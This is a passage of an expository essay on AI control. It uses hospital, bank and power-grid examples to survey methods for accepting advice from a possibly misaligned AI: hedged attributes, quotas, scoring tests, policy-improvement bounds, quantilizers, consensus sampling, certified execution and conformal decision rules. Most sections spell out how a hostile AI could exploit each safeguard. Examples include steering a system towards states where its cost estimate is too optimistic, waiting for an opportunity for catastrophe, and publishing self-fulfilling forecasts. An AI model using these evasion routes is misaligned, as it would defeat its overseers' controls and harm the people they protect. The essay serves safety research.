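| none | none | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| just under 20% | just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 80% | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 70% | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 60% | −0.6 | 0.4 |

At 20% the worst case suddenly doubles, because the AI can now report that exactly half of the remaining 80% need treatment, which is enough for the doctor to treat them all. That 80% may include every healthy patient and only half of the ill ones, in which case treating them all gives a payoff of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

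Fudenberg and Liang call the outcome just short of this jump the *hedge point*. The frontier now has two segments. Between distrust and hedge, possible gain and possible harm still increase by equal amounts. Between hedge and trust, gaining another 0.2 in the good case adds 0.4 of possible harm. The overseer can reach the middle of the second segment by choosing between the two attributes with a coin toss, for payoffs of −0.4 and 0.3, which is better than isolating 30% of patients. An overseer who weighs the two cases should trust the AI if α is below one third, hedge if α is between one third and one half, and otherwise give it nothing.

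If more than half of a group needs treatment, the default is to treat everyone, and the AI can help only by identifying people not to treat. Fudenberg and Liang describe a hospital with two such groups, which have the following payoffs.

| Need in the group | Distrust (worst, best) | Hedge (worst, best) | Trust (worst, best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30, 0.30 | 0, 0.60 | −0.35, 0.65 |
| 52% | 0.04, 0.04 | 0, 0.08 | −0.48, 0.52 |

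In the 65% group, moving from trust to hedge lowers the best case by 0.05 and raises the worst case by 0.35, so it is worthwhile once α exceeds 12.5%. In the 52% group, the same move lowers the best case by 0.44 and raises the worst case by 0.48, so the hospital should wait until α is about 48%. The thresholds differ because, after the hedge, the AI can still influence the treatment of nearly 30% of the first group but only 4% of the second. Once α exceeds 50%, the hospital should stop using the AI in every group.

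At exactly 50% need, there is no separate hedge point. If an attribute isolates 1% of patients, the AI can have the doctor treat either that 1% or the other 99%, and the possible harm is the same either way. At worst, the 99% includes all the healthy patients and 49 of every 50 ill ones, for a payoff of 0.49 − 0.50 = −0.01.

### Attributes that can't say too much

So far, need among the patients an attribute isolates could take any value consistent with the records, but a doctor may know more. For example, some heartbeat patterns might be strong evidence that a patient needs an ablation, while no pattern could rule one out. Fudenberg and Liang's extension lets the overseer choose attributes with known lower and upper bounds on need, and both the truth and the report must fall within those bounds.

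The overseer should never lower the upper bound, because an aligned AI does the most good when it can find patients who certainly need treatment. Raising the lower bound, t, ensures that even the worst selection of patients includes some who need treatment. But at least a fraction t of the patients left over must then need treatment too, so fewer of the ill can be in a group where everyone needs treatment. That group can contain at most (p − t)/(1 − t) of all patients.

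If p is at most one third, the best lower bound is

t = 1 − √((1 − p)/(2α))

for α between (1 − p)/2 and 1/(2(1 − p)). Below that range the overseer should set no lower bound, and above it the overseer should not use the AI. When 25% of patients need treatment, the range runs from 37.5% to 66.7%. At α = 50%, the formula gives a lower bound of 13.4%, and the attribute should isolate 13.4% of patients (the two numbers coincide only because α is one half). The payoff is 0.134 in the best case and about −0.098 in the worst, so the average is slightly positive. Without the lower bound, the overseer could not have come out ahead at α = 50%.

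A hospital should therefore give the AI attributes that identify a rare group with a definite need for treatment, and pool everyone else. The hospital could then benefit even from an AI that is more likely than not to be misaligned. But it would have to know that the bound is true without ever having studied how the attribute relates to need. If nobody in the isolated 13.4% needed treatment, the loss would be 0.134 rather than 0.098. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that future work could derive the bounds from the statistical properties of the attributes.

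### Fixing how many people are treated

In a June 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Liang replace the report with a quota. The overseer fixes the share of each group to be treated, and the AI chooses the patients. An auditor can count treatments without understanding how the AI chose the patients. If 40% need treatment and the quota is 40%, the worst case is −0.4 instead of −0.6, and the best case is still 0.4. They show that asking for a model and acting on it never does better than a quota, because it also lets a misaligned AI choose how many people to treat. A quota would also remove the incentive to lie for an AI that earns a fee per treatment, since a false report could no longer increase the number of treatments.

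With a quota and unrestricted attributes, the hedge point disappears and every group has a straight frontier, along which any best-case gain comes with an equal worst-case loss. Fudenberg and Liang therefore warn against relying on quotas alone, which limit the size of the gain and loss without improving their ratio. Bounds on the attributes improve the ratio. In one of their examples, four ninths of patients need treatment and the overseer gives the worst case a weight of 62.5%. Without bounds, the overseer should ignore the AI. With a lower bound of one third and a quota of one sixth, the payoffs are 0.167 in the best case and −0.056 in the worst, so the weighted average is positive.

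An overseer who can use both tools should give up on the AI last in groups close to 50% need. Fudenberg and Liang illustrate this with three age groups. Solving their model for the weight on the worst case at which the overseer should stop using the AI gives these figures:

| Age group | Need | Stop using the AI when α reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 10% | 56% |
| 40 to 75 | 70% | 71% |
| 18 to 39 | 44% | 90% |

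The lower bound can't exceed the average need in the group. It can be as high as 44% in the youngest group, but it can't exceed 10% in the oldest. Treating people who have a 44% chance of needing treatment does little harm, even if the AI chose them maliciously.

### When the records are wrong

The theory assumes that the recorded figures are accurate, but the limit on harm from a rare attribute holds despite some errors. If the recorded figure is 25% but only 10% of patients need treatment, the AI must match 25% to pass the check, which still keeps the doctor from treating the other 99%. The mistake is a bigger problem for an honest AI, because a report of the true 10% would fail the check.

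An error in the frequency of the attribute is more dangerous. If 1% of the patients in the records have the attribute but 20% of the hospital's current patients do, a misaligned AI can get 20% of current patients treated needlessly.

### A hostile AI and an unlucky world

The worst case combines a hostile AI with an unfavourable true relationship, and an overseer might think that combination unlikely. In an appendix to the 2025 version, Fudenberg and Liang treat the two separately for populations where less than a third need treatment. If the relationship is unfavourable with probability β, the trust point becomes (−βp, (1 − β)p).

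The harm shrinks because the mixed cases both have a payoff of zero. If the AI is aligned but the attribute is useless, the AI says so and the docter treats nobody. If the AI is misaligned but the isolated patients do need treatment, the AI can't get anyone else treated, so the most it can do is deny that the attribute matters. When the cases are weighted by their probabilities, the AI is worth using whenever α + β is less than 1. A doctor who saw a 20% chance of an unfavourable relationship could use an AI that was 75% likely to be misaligned.

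That reassurance does not apply to populations where 40% of people need the treatment. In the 40/60 example, the attribute identified exactly which patients were ill, and the hostile AI used it to give the treatment to everyone else.

Fudenberg and Liang leave open what happens with an AI that shares only some of the overseer's aims. They note that the proof that two-valued attributes are enough no longer works if such an AI is possible.

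### Taking the report at face value

Fudenberg and Liang's doctor acts on any admissible report as if it were true, even while suspecting the AI is hostile. Discounting the report might seem better. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an adviser who tells the truth with a known probability and otherwise may say anything. Their overseer also knows how informative a truthful adviser would be, which Fudenberg and Liang's doctor does not know.

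The rule with the best worst-case payoff uses a *trust region*. The overseer accepts a forecast inside the region and replaces one outside it with a forecast on the boundary. For example, a doctor choosing a dose might accept any forecast between 20% and 70%, and treat a forecast of 95% as 70%. This stops a hostile adviser from causing a drastic action with an extreme claim.

When an overseer with no private information makes a yes-or-no decision, however, the best rule is almost always to accept every forecast or ignore them all. So the doctor's credulity is not necessarily a mistake. If 40% of patients need treatment and the AI knows which ones, following it gains 0.4 when it is aligned and loses up to 0.6 when it is not, so following it is worthwhile only if the AI is more than 60% likely to be aligned. Discounting the forecasts can't lower this threshold, but hiding information can. With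 an attribute that isolates just under 20% of patients, the possible gain and loss are equal, and on Fudenberg and Liang's weighting the AI only has to be more than 50% likely to be aligned.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that if the probability is below one half, no way of using the advice can guarantee an improvement in a yes-or-no decision of this kind. When the world has many possible states instead of two, the required probability can be much lower, in some cases as low as one divided by the number of states.

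They also find that their overseer should never reveal private information to the adviser. This conflicts with the remedy of calibrating the AI's forecasts to the doctor's own opinion when the doctor knows something the AI does not. An honest AI needs that opinion to give forecasts the doctor can safely follow, but a hostile AI could use it to work out which false forecasts the doctor will act on.

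## Can plans be accepted when the alternatives are never observed?

The rules for switching between a default and an AI depend on how both recommendations would have turned out, so an overseer who sees only the result of the action taken can't apply them.

Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat each patient, an AI makes its own recommendation, and nobody finds out whether an untreated patient would have benefited. The payoffs are the usual 1, −1 and 0. The hospital wants to know whether the doctor or the AI is better informed. Babichenko gives an example, recast here in terms of treatment, in which honest behaviour does not reveal the answer. Each row covers a third of the patients.

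| Doctor | AI | Result the hospital sees | Chance of benefit if the AI knows more | Chance of benefit if the doctor knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do not treat | do not treat | none | 0% | 40% |
| do not treat | treat | none | 80% | 40% |
| treat | treat | 80% benefit | 80% | 80% |

The hospital's records are the same in both cases, which differ only for patients the doctor leaves untreated. But putting the AI in charge would gain 0.2 per patient in the first case and lose about 0.07 in the second.

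### Making the two compete

Babichenko asks whether a test can do better if both parties know about it and care only about winning. The better-informed party knows everything the other knows, plus something that would improve its decisions. A *scoring test* gives each round a score based on the two choices and the observed result. The decision maker wins if the long-run average score is positive, and the adviser wins if it is negative.

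If the decision maker and the adviser choose at the same moment, a scoring test can always identify which of them is better informed. With two options, and payoffs rescaled to be at least 1, the score is the observed payoff if their choices match and minus that payoff if they differ. The decision maker therefore tries to match the adviser's choice, while the adviser tries to choose differently.

To avoid being exploited, the decision maker has to choose at random, with odds that depend on what each option is worth. If the options are worth 9 and 1, the right odds are 10% for the first and 90% for the second. The expected score is then 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 if the adviser picks the first, and also zero if the adviser picks the second. A decision maker who knows at least as much as the adviser can always find these odds and secure a tie, which counts as a win. One who knows less will sometimes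 get the odds wrong, which the adviser can exploit.

But this decision maker chooses the better option only 10% of the time and earns 1.8 per round when 9 was available. The test shows who knows more by giving the decision maker a reason to decide badly.

### A safe project and a risky one

Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half of what the decision maker could have gained. Choosing by coin toss also guarantees half, and it requires no information.

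The proof uses a choice between a safe and a risky project. Suppose the safe project pays 100, and the risky one pays 1,000,000 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. Both parties know the risky project's chance of success, p. If p is zero, the safe project is worth a hundred times as much as the risky one. If p is 1%, the risky project is worth about 10,000, a hundred times as much as the safe one. A good decision maker would therefore switch completely from the safe project to the risky one as p rises from zero to 1%.

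The test prevents this switch. To keep the adviser from exploiting a predictable choice, the decision maker must take the risky project with probability

1/(1 + L(p))

where L(p) is the expected penalty for taking it when the adviser chose the safe one, on a scale where matching on the safe project scores 1. The test sees only whether the project succeeded, so L(p) changes in a straight line as p goes from 0 to 1. It also can't fall below zero anywhere on that line, so in the first hundredth of the way it can fall by at most a hundredth of its starting value. A decision maker who takes the risky project 50% of the time when it is worthless will therefore take it at most 50.3% of the time when p is 1%. Raising both figures wastes more in the first case, and lowering them wastes more in the second.

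This limit applies only to tests that score every round the same way. An overseer could instead run the test in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in all the others. Only 100 of the first 10,000 rounds would then be tests. Babichenko shows that a test of this type can identify the better-informed party with a probability as close to 1 as the overseer likes, without lowering the long-run average payoff.

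### When one party sees the other's choice

In practice, an AI usually advises before the doctor decides, or reviews the decision afterwards. When the two choose in turn, no scoring test can always identify which of them is better informed, whichever goes first.

There is an exception if one option is safe, meaning its payoff is known, and the adviser goes first. The score is zero whenever the decision maker takes the safe option. Otherwise it is the amount by which the adviser's recommendation turned out worse than the alternative. A doctor who knows more than the AI can win this test by treating only the patients she knows the AI is wrong about. This helps patients the AI wrongly advised against treating, but harms those it wrongly advised treating. She also has a reason not to treat patients when the AI rightly recommends it, because she would expect treating them to lower her score.

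If the doctor decides first, even this exception disappears. An AI that reviews her decisions may correctly predict that an untreated patient would have benefited from treatment, but it cannot prove it.

Babichenko describes two changes that would solve the problem. One is to ask both parties to forecast the result of the action taken and compare their squared errors. The other is to let each party make the decisions for a while and compare the results. Assigning patients at random to the doctor or the AI would make the second comparison fair, but the hospital would have to carry out the AI's plans before knowing whether they were safe. Comparing forecasts avoids this risk, but a hostile AI could forecast the doctor's results accurately and still propose harmful plans.

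An overseer who can't tell whether the AI knows more than they do can still limit the harm from accepting its plans by trusting something other than the AI, such as past records, the range of past behaviour, or a program that checks each step.

### Testing a plan on past decisions

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Records of the default can contain evidence about an untried policy if the default sometimes took the actions the new policy would take.

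Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned this into an acceptance rule in 2015, under the name *high-confidence policy improvement*. As *TAME* (2026) describes it, the overseer uses data set aside for the purpose to calculate a figure that the new policy's performance very probably exceeds, and accepts the policy only if

lower bound on the new policy > performance of the default

To estimate the new policy's performance, the overseer multiplies each recorded payoff by a weight, which is the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded action divided by the probability that the default took it. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explains that the user chooses both the performance to guarantee and the permitted chance of error, δ.

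Suppose a hospital has been giving a drug to a random 20% of patients. Of these, 80% recovered, compared with 50% of the others, so 56% recovered overall. The AI proposes giving the drug to everyone. Each treated patient then has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each untreated patient a weight of zero, and the estimated recovery rate is 80%. Because the weighted payoffs range from 0 to 5, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality subtracts

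5 × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

for n patients. With δ at 5% and 1,000 patients, this is 19 points. The lower bound is 61%, and the hospital accepts the plan. With 300 patients the bound is 45%, and it refuses.

If the default rarely did what the AI proposes, there are again too few observed outcomes to judge the proposal. If only 2% of patients had received the drug, the weights would be 50, and records from 1,000 patients would give no useful bound. If no patients had received it, even unlimited records would not give one.

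The rule is also vulnerable to an AI that submits many plans. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that picking the most ambitious plan that still looks safe favours plans whose risk the data happen to understate. If δ is 5%, five of a hundred harmful plans could be accepted by luck. The hospital can divide δ by the number of plans, but the amount subtracted in the example then rises from 19 points to 31, and the plan to treat everyone is rejected.

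*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the rule repeatedly, comparing each new driving policy with the last one accepted. *TAME* points out that losses can accumulate this way when there are several objectives. For example, if a hospital accepts any plan that improves recovery and raises the complication rate by at most one percentage point, twenty accepted plans could raise it by twenty points. The hospital can prevent this by also comparing each plan with the original default.

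The overseer doesn't have to trust the AI's account of its plan, but does have to trust the records. If doctors gave the drug to patients who looked stronger and didn't record it, the weights are wrong. Future cases must also resemble the recorded ones. A plan can contain an instruction for a situation that isn't in the records. If the situation arises once in 10,000 cases, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 records contain no example of it.

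### Accepting a plan only if it helps under every remaining model

An overseer may know roughly how a process works but not exactly. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, collect all the models that the data have not excluded into a set M. Let ρ(π, m) be the expected payoff of policy π if model m is true. They choose the policy that maximises

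min over m in M of [ρ(π, m) − ρ(default, m)]

The default scores zero on this measure, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true model is in M, the chosen policy can't be worse than the default.

The formula compares the two policies under the same model, which can change whether a plan is accepted. Suppose a new plan for admitting hospital patients is certain to gain 1 over the default. What happens after admission is worth 10 in a mild flu season and −10 in a severe one, whichever policy the hospital uses. The new plan is worth 11 or −9, and the default 10 or −10. A more common test compares the new plan's worst case with the default's best case, −9 against 10, and rejects the plan. Petrik and colleagues' formula gives +1, because the plan is better by 1 in either season.

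Sometimes only a random choice between plans improves on the default under every model. In another of their examples, the default earns 2 under the first model and 1 under the second. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 and 2. Each alternative only matches the default under one of the models, but a coin toss between them gains 0.5 on average under both.

The size of M depends on the number of observations. For a process with ten states and two actions, the formula gives the following limits on the error in the predicted probability of any event. The limits hold for all states and actions at once with 95% confidence.

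| Observations of each action in each state | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 80 points |
| 100 | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 8 points |

The method can use the AI's plan in states with plenty of data and the default elsewhere. Finding the best policy exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on all large problems. Petrik and colleagues therefore use an approximation that treats the effects of the default's actions as known. In a simulation of customers using a website, this approximation improved on the default even with few observations. A policy computed as if the estimated model were correct could do much worse than the default.

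The AI can suggest plans, but its claims don't count as evidence, so they can't help a plan pass the test. However, the overseer may have to refuse good plans. The hospital in the earlier example knows that 40% of its patients need treatment but has never studied the attribute that the AI uses. For any group the AI might propose treating, treatment is worse than doing nothing under some admissible model, so the hospital would keep its default. A hospital that accepted admissible reports could gain 0.4 per patient or lose 0.6.

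### Limiting how selective the AI can be

Another approach doesn't require the overseer to measure harm. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, an alternative to an AI that always picks the action it rates highest. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) uses the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is, as an example of trusted behaviour. A quantilizer ranks these actions and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

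If the trusted behaviour includes an action with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm of each action and adding up gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted behaviour

A disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted behaviour therefore has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance at q = 0.01. This holds even if a hostile AI ranks the disaster first, because the AI doesn't control the draw. Similarly, if an overseer samples 100 trusted plans and lets the AI pick one, the chance that any of the 100 is disastrous is at most 100 in a million.

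The table compares this limit with the benefit from an honest AI looking for an excellent plan, when one in a thousand trusted plans is excellent.

| q | Highest chance of disaster | Chance of an excellent plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

Taylor proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee of this type. If an AI can take even one action that the trusted behaviour never includes, the expected harm has no limit, since nothing is known about that action.

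The bound counts harm separately from benefit. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) shows that the bound can fail if the overseer knows only that harm and benefit balance on average. Suppose half of the trusted plans have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half have a hidden harm of 10. The average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might draw only from the harmful half.

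Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the AI's score differed from the real aim. On all three tasks, they did better than systems that maximised the score. But the strictest quantilizer clearly beat imitation of the human demonstrations on only one task, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

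Repeated use weakens the protection. At a one-in-ten-thousand risk per decision, an overseer who makes 10,000 decisions should expect up to one disaster, compared with 0.01 under the trusted behaviour. Drawing each step of a plan separately can be worse, because the factors multiply. If a ten-step plan uses q = 0.1 at every step, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted behaviour. Drawing the whole plan at once keeps the factor at ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy.

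### What developers use instead

Developers commonly penalise a model for departing from trusted behaviour. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most systems that train models on human preferences as of 2026 penalise the *KL divergence* from a reference policy. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability for an action to the reference policy's, averaged over the actions the new policy takes.

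KL divergence averages the logs of probability ratios, so it can stay small even when the ratio for one action is very large. Suppose a policy raises the probability of a disastrous action from one in a million to 1% and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the action is 10,000 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make it at most 100 times as likely.

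*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers an AI that maximises a score with *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning that huge overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A policy can then earn a very high score at a small KL divergence from the reference while being no more useful. Bounding the score prevents this. Stricter selection may not help even the honest AI in the table above. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which heavy-tailed errors can make the actions with the highest scores worse than those with slightly lower scores.

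Quantilizers and KL penalties share the weakness that the trusted behaviour is often itself a model's output. If people would take a disastrous action one time in a million, but a model trained to imitate them takes it one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make that action 10% likely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that staying close to an imitation of trusted behaviour can still lead to bad policies, and proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

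Prinster and colleagues address how to choose q. Their method caps the ratio of the AI's probability of taking an action to a safe policy's, and uses data from the safe policy to find the highest cap that keeps expected harm below the user's limit. The system then draws actions from the AI and rejects some at random to respect the cap. In a biomolecular design task, moderate risk control even improved results, because the AI wasted fewer attempts on molecules that could not be made. The guarantee requires the safe policy's data to record the harm, and assumes that the world still responds to actions as it did when those data were collected.

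### Using several AIs as the trusted behaviour

An overseer might have no trusted behaviour to draw from but several AIs, some of which are probably safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, want to prevent harms that inspection can't find, such as a security flaw hidden in a long program. Their algorithm draws an output from one of k models at random and looks up the probability that each model gives it. It accepts the output with probability

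average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all k

The method gives no answer if it has accepted nothing after R attempts. This limits the chance of a harmful output to at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and the overseer doesn't need to know which models those are.

For example, suppose there are three models and s is two. If a hostile model proposes a sabotaged program that the other two would never write, the two lowest probabilities are zero, so the algorithm rejects it. If all three models are equally likely to write a program, the algorithm always accepts it. With R = 10 and two models that each have a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the algorithm's chance of harm is at most one in 100,000.

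The overseer has to trust that at least s of the models are safe, which is hard to justify if they are copies of one AI. Even safe models may rarely agree closely enough for the algorithm to answer, and the risk adds up over repeated requests. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a way to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task.

### Carrying out only the part that passes a check

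For some plans, software can check each step before anyone acts. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study tasks such as running a battery or scheduling power plants. A trusted but slow program called a solver can find a good next action. An AI can propose several steps quickly, but they may break the rules.

In their system, a verifier simulates the AI's plan and cuts it off before the first step that would break a rule. A second component, the value estimate V, predicts the cost of the rest of the task from any state if the solver handled it. The system carries out the longest remaining part of the plan for which

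cost of the steps + V(state afterwards) ≤ (1 + τ) × V(state now)

where τ is the permitted excess. If no part qualifies, the solver chooses the next action.

Suppose the estimated cost of finishing the task is 100 and τ is 4%, so the limit is 104. The first three steps of a plan cost 30 and leave an estimated cost of 73, for a total of 103. Adding the fourth step would bring the total to 107, so the system carries out only the first three steps and then asks the AI for a new plan.

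If the verifier is correct and the solver can always find a permitted action, no action that breaks a rule is carried out, whatever the AI proposes. The excess cost, however, can be a larger fraction than τ. If V is wrong by at most ε, each accepted part of a plan can add up to τ times the true remaining cost, plus (2 + τ)ε. For example, if τ is 4% and ε is 1, four accepted parts that begin with remaining costs of 100, 75, 50 and 25 could add 10 through the tolerance and about 8 through the error in V, for a total excess of about 18%.

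Zhou and colleagues tried the system with six language models. When the models acted directly on the battery task, Gemma-4-12B broke a rule in 98% of runs and Gemma-4-E4B in every run. With the checks in place, none of the six models broke a rule. On power-plant scheduling, the average run with Qwen3-8B was about three times as fast as a run that used the solver at every step, at 2.1% extra cost.

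The cost check mattered even when every action was permitted. With only the verifier in place, a simple forecasting program ran the battery at a cost 44.5% higher than the solver's. Adding the value estimate cut the excess to 0.6%, while still avoiding 60% of the calls to the solver.

The tests also included adversaries that knew exactly how the system worked. One tried to break rules and succeeded in every run without the checks. With the checks, it never succeeded because the system rejected all its proposals, but this left the solver to do all the work, so the AI saved no time. Another adversary tried to run up costs within the rules. On power-plant scheduling, it pushed costs past the nominal allowance without breaking any rules.

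That result points to a weakness in the limit on cost. The overseer can measure the likely error in V on a sample of states, but the resulting guarantee depends on the system later reaching similar states. A hostile AI helps choose those later states, so it could steer the system towards ones where V is too optimistic.

The verifier needs rules that a program can apply and an accurate simulation of what each action will do. Both are available for a battery. In a hospital, software can check a plan against maximum doses and known drug interactions, but no rule can determine whether a particular patient will benefit from the treatment. The value estimate is a forecast of that benefit, and the hospital needs separate reasons to trust it.

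## What if one accepted prediction can cause irreversible damage?

Most of the rules described so far limit the total or average loss over many decisions. They require an overseer who sees each loss soon enough to respond to it, can lose only a fixed amount on any one decision, and can return to the default at any time. A doctor who stops following a bad AI after ten needless treatments roughly meets these conditions. But a laboratory that releases a modified organism on an AI's advice can't take the organism back and may not learn of the damage for years.

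### A limit on the average

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a rule with a guarantee that assumes nothing about how accurate the AI is or how outcomes arise. The overseer controls a number λ, and a higher λ means bolder decisions. After each decision the overseer observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ as follows:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

Here ε is the average loss the overseer is aiming for and η sets the size of the steps.

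Suppose the doctor treats a patient only if the AI's forecast exceeds 1 − λ. A needless treatment counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0. The target is 1%, η is 0.05, and λ starts at 0.5, so the doctor at first treats patients with forecasts above 50%. Each needless treatment raises this threshold by 4.95 percentage points, and every other patient lowers it by 0.05 points, so it takes 99 other patients to offset one needless treatment.

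To get the bound, add up all the updates over T patients. The total change in λ is η times (εT − total loss), and rearranging gives

total loss = εT + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/η, with the last λ taken after patient T.

The second term stays small because λ can't fall far. When λ is zero or less, no forecast exceeds 1 − λ, so the doctor treats nobody, there are no losses, and λ rises again. This means λ can never be more than one step, η, below zero. Over 10,000 patients, the doctor therefore gives at most 100 + 0.5/0.05 + 1 = 111 needless treatments.

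A hostile AI can cause almost all of the failures that the guarantee permits. If it forecasts 100% for every healthy patient, the doctor treats the first 11 and then about one in every hundred, or about 110 in total. The guarantee holds throughout, because a target of 1% over 10,000 decisions permits about 100 failures. The rule treats 100 deaths the same as 100 wasted procedures.

The rule can even cause failures itself, because λ keeps rising while nothing goes wrong. With a perfect AI, λ passes 1 after about 1,000 patients, and the doctor then starts treating people with a forecast of zero. By the end, about 90 people have been treated needlessly. The doctor can prevent this by capping λ at 0.5, and the limit of 111 still applies.

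Not every problem has a setting as safe as "treat nobody". Lekeufack and colleagues assume only that if λ stays at or below some safe value for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is within the target. The assumption covers several steps because a robot, for example, may need that long to change course. They acknowledge that such a value might not exist and that the overseer needs domain knowledge to find one. In one of their simulations, a robot crosses a plaza among pedestrians and tries to keep an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. It avoided collisions when η was large enough, but hit people when η was close to zero because it adapted too slowly. Meeting the average does not by itself rule out a collision, whatever the value of η, because a robot that stays 2.03 metres away for 99 steps and hits someone on the hundredth still averages more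 than two metres.

The losses also have to arrive in time. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) uses the same rule for several agents that move around one another and learn only after a delay whether their predictions were right. A short delay does little harm. But if a hospital treats 1,000 patients before the first result comes in, λ stays the same until then, and a hostile AI can have all 1,000 treated needlessly.

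Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that limits the expected loss on the next single decision. The overseer takes n recorded cases and picks the boldest λ with an average loss on those cases of at most

ε − (1 − ε)/n

For a target of 1%, this requires at least 99 cases, even if none of them contains a loss. For a catastrophe with a target of one in a million, it requires at least 999,999. The overseer must also know what every setting of λ would have led to in each recorded case, and the next case has to be like the recorded ones. An overseer may be able to meet these requirements for a conveyor belt, but not for the release of a modified organism, because there haven't been a million comparable releases to learn from.

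### One loss that outweighs the gains

Suppose an AI earns the overseer 1 more than the default in each of 10,000 decisions, then recommends an action that loses 1,000,000. The overseer uses (A,B)-Prod, the rule that kept the loss relative to the default below 1.4. That limit applies when a single decision can make a difference of at most 1. If a decision can make a difference of up to 1,000,000, the overseer has to divide all payoffs by 1,000,000 before applying the rule, which raises the limit to 1.4 million in the original units.

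| | Payoffs scaled to ordinary decisions | Payoffs scaled to the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from the first 10,000 decisions | about 9,700 | about 150 |
| Chance of following the AI on the last decision | almost 100% | 1.5% |
| Expected loss on the last decision | about 1,000,000 | about 15,000 |
| Guaranteed limit on the loss relative to the default | none | 1.4 million |

Scaling gains and losses to the size of the catastrophe makes the ordinary gains so small that they barely affect the rule's output. The AI's influence therefore never rises above its starting value of 1.5%. Even so, the overseer's expected loss is a hundred times the gains from the AI, and the guarantee allows a much larger loss.

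A long record without a catastrophe doesn't show that the risk is low enough either. After 10,000 such decisions, an overseer can be 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe per decision is below about 0.03%. But a chance of one in a million is enough to cancel a gain of 1 per decision here, and it would take about three million decisions without a catastrophe to show with the same confidence that the chance is lower than that. This calculation also assumes that the chance is the same for every decision, which may be false if the AI is waiting for a particular opportunity to cause harm.

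### Forecasts that make themselves true

A harmful forecast can also improve the AI's record. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm, and an AI publishes a forecast that they all read. If the forecast gives a high chance of failure, they withdraw their money, and the bank almost certainly fails.

| Published forecast | Depositors | Chance of failure | Expected squared error |
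|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | leave their money | 10% | 0.09 |
| 99% | withdraw it | 99% | 0.0099 |

Either forecast becomes true if the AI publishes it, so either would pass a calibration test. An accuracy test favours the second, because its expected error is about nine times smaller. If the developer rewards the AI for accuracy on outcomes that its forecasts affect, training favours whichever forecast makes those outcomes easier to predict, whether or not the AI wants the bank to fail.

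Comparing payoffs with the default doesn't reveal the problem. Given that the bank failed, a depositor who withdrew money on the AI's advice did better than one who left it in. Regret is calculated with the failure held fixed, so the advice counts as a gain. To see the harm, the overseer would have to know what would have happened to the bank under the other forecast.

The same thing can happen in a hospital. If an AI predicts that a patient will not survive, and the doctors therefore withdraw treatment, the prediction is recorded as correct when the patient dies.

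### A default that gets worse

Comparisons with the default are also less reassuring if the default deteriorates. Suppose a hospital's doctors score 0.3 per patient on their own judgement and an AI scores 0.35, so the hospital follows the AI. The doctors now rarely decide anything alone, and the score they would get on their own falls by 2% a month, to about 0.145 after three years. If the AI's score had also slipped to 0.15 by then, it would still beat the default. The hospital would be doing half as well as it did before it had the AI, and going back to the doctors' judgement would make things slightly worse.

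The hospital could instead compare the AI with the original figure of 0.3. It would then notice the decline, but it would still have no doctors who could achieve 0.3.

This kind of decay can remove the safe setting that the proof in conformal decision theory depends on. Suppose the target is a 1% failure rate and doctors working alone fail with 0.5% of patients. Lowering λ then brings the average back to the target. But if the doctors' failure rate has risen to 2%, lowering λ can't bring the average below 2%, and the hospital has 200 failures in 10,000 decisions rather than 100.

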